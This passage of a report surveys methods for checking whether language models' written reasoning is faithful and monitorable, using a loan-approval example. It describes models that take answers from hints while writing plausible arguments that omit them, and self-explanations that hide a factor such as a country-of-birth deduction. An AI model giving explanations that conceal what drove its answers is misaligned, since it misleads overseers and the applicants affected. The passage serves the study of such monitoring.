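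Chen and colleagues' design is strong because the two prompts differ only in the hint. A lender could audit a language model that assesses loan applications in the same way, by changing only the applicant's country of birth, seeing whether the decision changed, and checking whether the reasoning mentioned the country. But like tests that use planted faults, this one covers only influences that somebody thought to vary. Using a hint takes hardly any reasoning, so low rates of mentioning hints don't show that models would leave out the steps of a long calculation.

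### Legibility and coverage

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose two measures in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They used a language model to score both and checked this method by degrading chains of thought to see whether the scores fell.

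The loan approval shows why legibility and coverage need separate scores. "The applicant has low debt, so approve" is easy to read, but it has poor coverage because low debt alone isn't sufficient for approval. "A1 B1 C1, 2A+B+2BC=5, ≥3, ok" covers the whole calculation, but few people could follow it without a key. Averaging the two scores would hide which problem a developer needs to fix.

Emmons and colleagues found high legibility and coverage in the leading models they tested on difficult problems, which is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results. A model that takes its answer from a hint might write a clear, plausible argument for that answer, and a reader could follow the argument to the same conclusion. The text would have good coverage even though it omitted the hint, because coverage measures whether the written reasons are enough for the answer, not whether those reasons produced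 it.

Newer models may not match the high scores of an earlier generation. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor.

### Using self-explanations to predict answers

Researchers also look for omissions by testing whether a model's explanation of its own answer helps people predict its other answers. Suppose a model gives the explanation that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation left out an exception that is reflected in the model's answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used such tests in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* and found that the explanations often led people to wrong predictions. Explanations that people found more plausible didn't reliably lead to better predictions.

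More recent results are more favourable. In the 2026 study of self-explanations that included 28 student volunteers, explanations improved predictions by both people and language models. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had altered the questions and which language model made the predictions.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, on questions about health, business and ethics. It reports the gain from an explanation as a share of the possible improvement. If a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, it has gained 5 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 25%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across models. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of its answers, which suggests that its own explanations contain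 some information an outside observer lacks.

The same study classified between 5% and 15% of self-explanations as seriously misleading. A lender that relied on the average gain would not know which applicants had received one. The test can expose an omission only if the altered questions vary what the explanation left out. If every altered loan application kept the same country of birth, a model could omit its 2-point deduction from every explanation without making any prediction worse.
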